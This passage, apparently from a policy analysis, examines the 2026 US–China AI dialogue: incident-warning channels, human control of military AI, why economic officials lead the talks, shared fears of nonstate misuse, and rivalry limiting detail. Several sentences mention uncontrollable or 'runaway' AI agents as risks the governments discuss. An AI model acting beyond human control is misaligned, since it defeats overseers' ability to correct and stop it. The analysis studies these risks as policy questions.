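Human involvement can also mean very little, since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour can't examine many of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

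The Lima promise was much narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but firmer because both governments wrote it down. They could have done the same in Shenzhen. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement after a separate meeting, and The Korea Times lists nuclear risk reduction among the statement's subjects, but not AI.

Back in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. At APEC he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are consistent if Trump would accept rules agreed with China but not global ones. No draft of such rules has been published, and his descriptions are too vague to tell what a company would have to do.

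Both governments put in writing the commitments in the first two rows of this table. The other rows are based on one government's account or on remarks.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | SI Dialogue, next exchange by November | AI dialogue, next session before the end of November | Agenda and participants |
| Warnings | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI-related incidents" | Threshold, staff and response |
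| Name of the technology | Both leaders chose "super intelligence" | Officials still say "AI" | Chinese confirmation |
| Military AI | Humans take part, at least in major operations | AI remains "under human control" | A text, and a definition of "involved" |
| Rules for developers | Both want "moderate regulations" (Trump) | General support for better governance | Any draft rule |

### The round reported for 27 November

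The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the US and China had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November and were discussing its agenda and participants. The newspaper did not identify who had confirmed the date. Neither government appears to have said by 5 December whether the dialogue took place or was postponed.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen may have counted as the promised exchange. The Korea Times interpreted the White House's wording that way in September, and Bessent said on 10 November that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue. But when the Chinese outlet Caixin published an article by Gilad Abiri on 24 November, five days after the meeting, it still described the next dialogue as due that month.

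The silence is weak evidence that the round slipped or produced nothing that either side wanted to announce. China's commerce ministry reported the first AI session within a day of the September talks. In late November it published an account of the first meeting of a US-China working group on agriculture. The account, which the Egyptian news site El Balad carried, also mentioned a video meeting of the new Board of Trade on 13 November. Since the ministry reported on the farm talks, it would probably have reported an AI agreement too. Officials may still have met quietly, since experts comparing ways to test models might prefer to avoid publicity.

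Bessent's speech of 10 November had indicated that testing was at least on the American agenda. Abiri, the legal scholar who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, proposed a similar subject in Caixin, namely what developers must do before they release a system. Testing is a sensible place to start because each country could run the same test on its own models and keep the results to itself. But a good test for hacking ability reveals something about what its designers know, so some officials will want to withhold the best tests.

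Relations worsened after Shenzhen. On 30 November the Trump administration warned American companies that China's business environment had deteriorated, and Beijing told the administration to stop its "malicious smearing" (WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). On 4 December Guo said that American export controls were creating a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*).

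The leaders still expect to meet at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The State Department announced on 12 November that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not yet confirmed it (La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026)). In an interview about two weeks before the summit, Trump again said Xi was coming (АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). Any new AI agreement in Miami will probably be bilateral, because the American hosts want the G20 to leave the subject to others.

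### Why economic officials lead the talks

Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but in 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice premier responsible for the economy, took over. The choice was probably practical. The two already met regularly, had their presidents' confidence, and had maintained a trade truce through eight rounds of consultations. An AI dialogue attached to those consultations can use their existing schedule and staff.

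It also brings in negotiators who control what the other side wants. The Treasury helped write the November chip rule, and the commerce ministry, whose work He Lifeng oversees, drafted China's export controls on AI. In principle, China could offer help on safety in return for easier access to chips. But Bessent presents the American lead as the best defense against Chinese models, so he is unlikely to give up any of it for a promise he cannot check.

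The arrangement makes talks about accidents depend on trade. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to News India Times. If it collapses in a dispute over tariffs or rare earths, the AI dialogue may stop with it, even though the danger from a runaway agent would not have changed. Beijing has broken off safety talks over other disputes before. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

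The other problem is that neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry has expertise in testing frontier models. The American testers at CAISI work for the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has differed with Bessent over chip restrictions. In China, the CAC and its standards committee know the most about model testing, and the Ministry of State Security has no visible part in the dialogue. If a list of participants is ever published, the presence of engineers from these bodies would be better evidence of serious work than statements calling the talks "candid".

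Having an economic official lead the talks also affects how AI is framed. A finance minister tends to see AI as a valuable industry with some dangers, while a security minister tends to see it as a danger from abroad. The Chinese government has directed its most suspicious account of AI at domestic readers and sent an economic planner to talk to the Americans. The security ministry may still be able to veto what He offers, but it has not stopped the talks.

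### Fear of third parties

One explanation for the talks is that both governments fear others will misuse AI. When they announced the dialogue in May, both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Yeni Şafak reported that Bessent's later list of possible subjects included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to nonstate actors. The alarm over Mythos that spring also fits this explanation.

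The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a good precedent for this kind of cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it while building thousands of warheads to use against each other. Neither had to disarm first, and both were safer if fewer countries had the bomb. Keeping dangerous AI away from criminals appeals to governments in the same way, because they can support it without admitting that their own systems are dangerous.

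However, the evidence is much better for the American side. Bessent named nonstate actors repeatedly, while the Chinese statements on the talks refer to governance, human control, and "risks and benefits". Chen's article is mostly about hostile states. Beijing may share the fear but prefer not to discuss it publicly, though its status as an AI power and the general improvement in relations would also explain why it agreed.

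The subject of third parties may not stay neutral either. Bessent said after Shenzhen that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", which he called dangerous. His claim is too sweeping, because Anthropic's reports describe hackers using Claude. But Chinese companies do release many of the most capable open models, so an agreement to keep powerful models from criminals would restrict them more than their American competitors. Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington was asking it to give up its main advantage in the world market. China's draft export controls and some Chinese companies' decisions to weaken their models' hacking capabilities suggest that Beijing might accept some limits, but probably as its own policy rather than in response to an American demand.

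I<br>

mproved relations supplied the occasion and misuse supplied a subject that both could accept. The fear alone was not enough in 2024, when officials who already worried about misuse met once and did not meet again.

### Rivalry and the missing details

The other explanation is that rivalry limited the substance of the talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. His administration tightened the chip rules three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. Neither government has offered to let the other examine its models.

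The US and China have set out trade terms far more precise than anything they have said about AI. In September they agreed to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China promised to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of the next two years (Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026)). But the tariff deal covers only "non-sensitive" goods, such as fish, toys and small appliances, where neither country loses much if the other does well. It shows that the two governments can agree on details where they are least in rivalry, but both regard AI as one of their most intense rivalries.

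Rivalry convincingly explains why nobody has discussed limits on computing power or a joint slowdown, since each would affect who leads. But it does not explain why the incident channel still has no announced office or telephone number, because naming one would reveal nothing about either country's models. Inexperience is a more likely cause, since the dialogue was barely two months old at the end of November, its leaders are not AI specialists, and there is no accepted unit for measuring how dangerous a model is, as there is for measuring coal.

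American dislike of regulation also matters. Kratsios objects to global governance of AI in principle, and would probably do so even if China had no AI industry. Henry Gao thinks Beijing would never trade political security for a safety agreement, but this is untested because no known American proposal would require such a trade.

The next few months should help show which explanation is better. If officials name contact points, agree on a few triggers and send a test message while the chip dispute continues, inexperience was the main obstacle. If the Board of Trade keeps producing detailed results but by the middle of 2027 the channel has still only been mentioned in two announcements, rivalry will be the better explanation.
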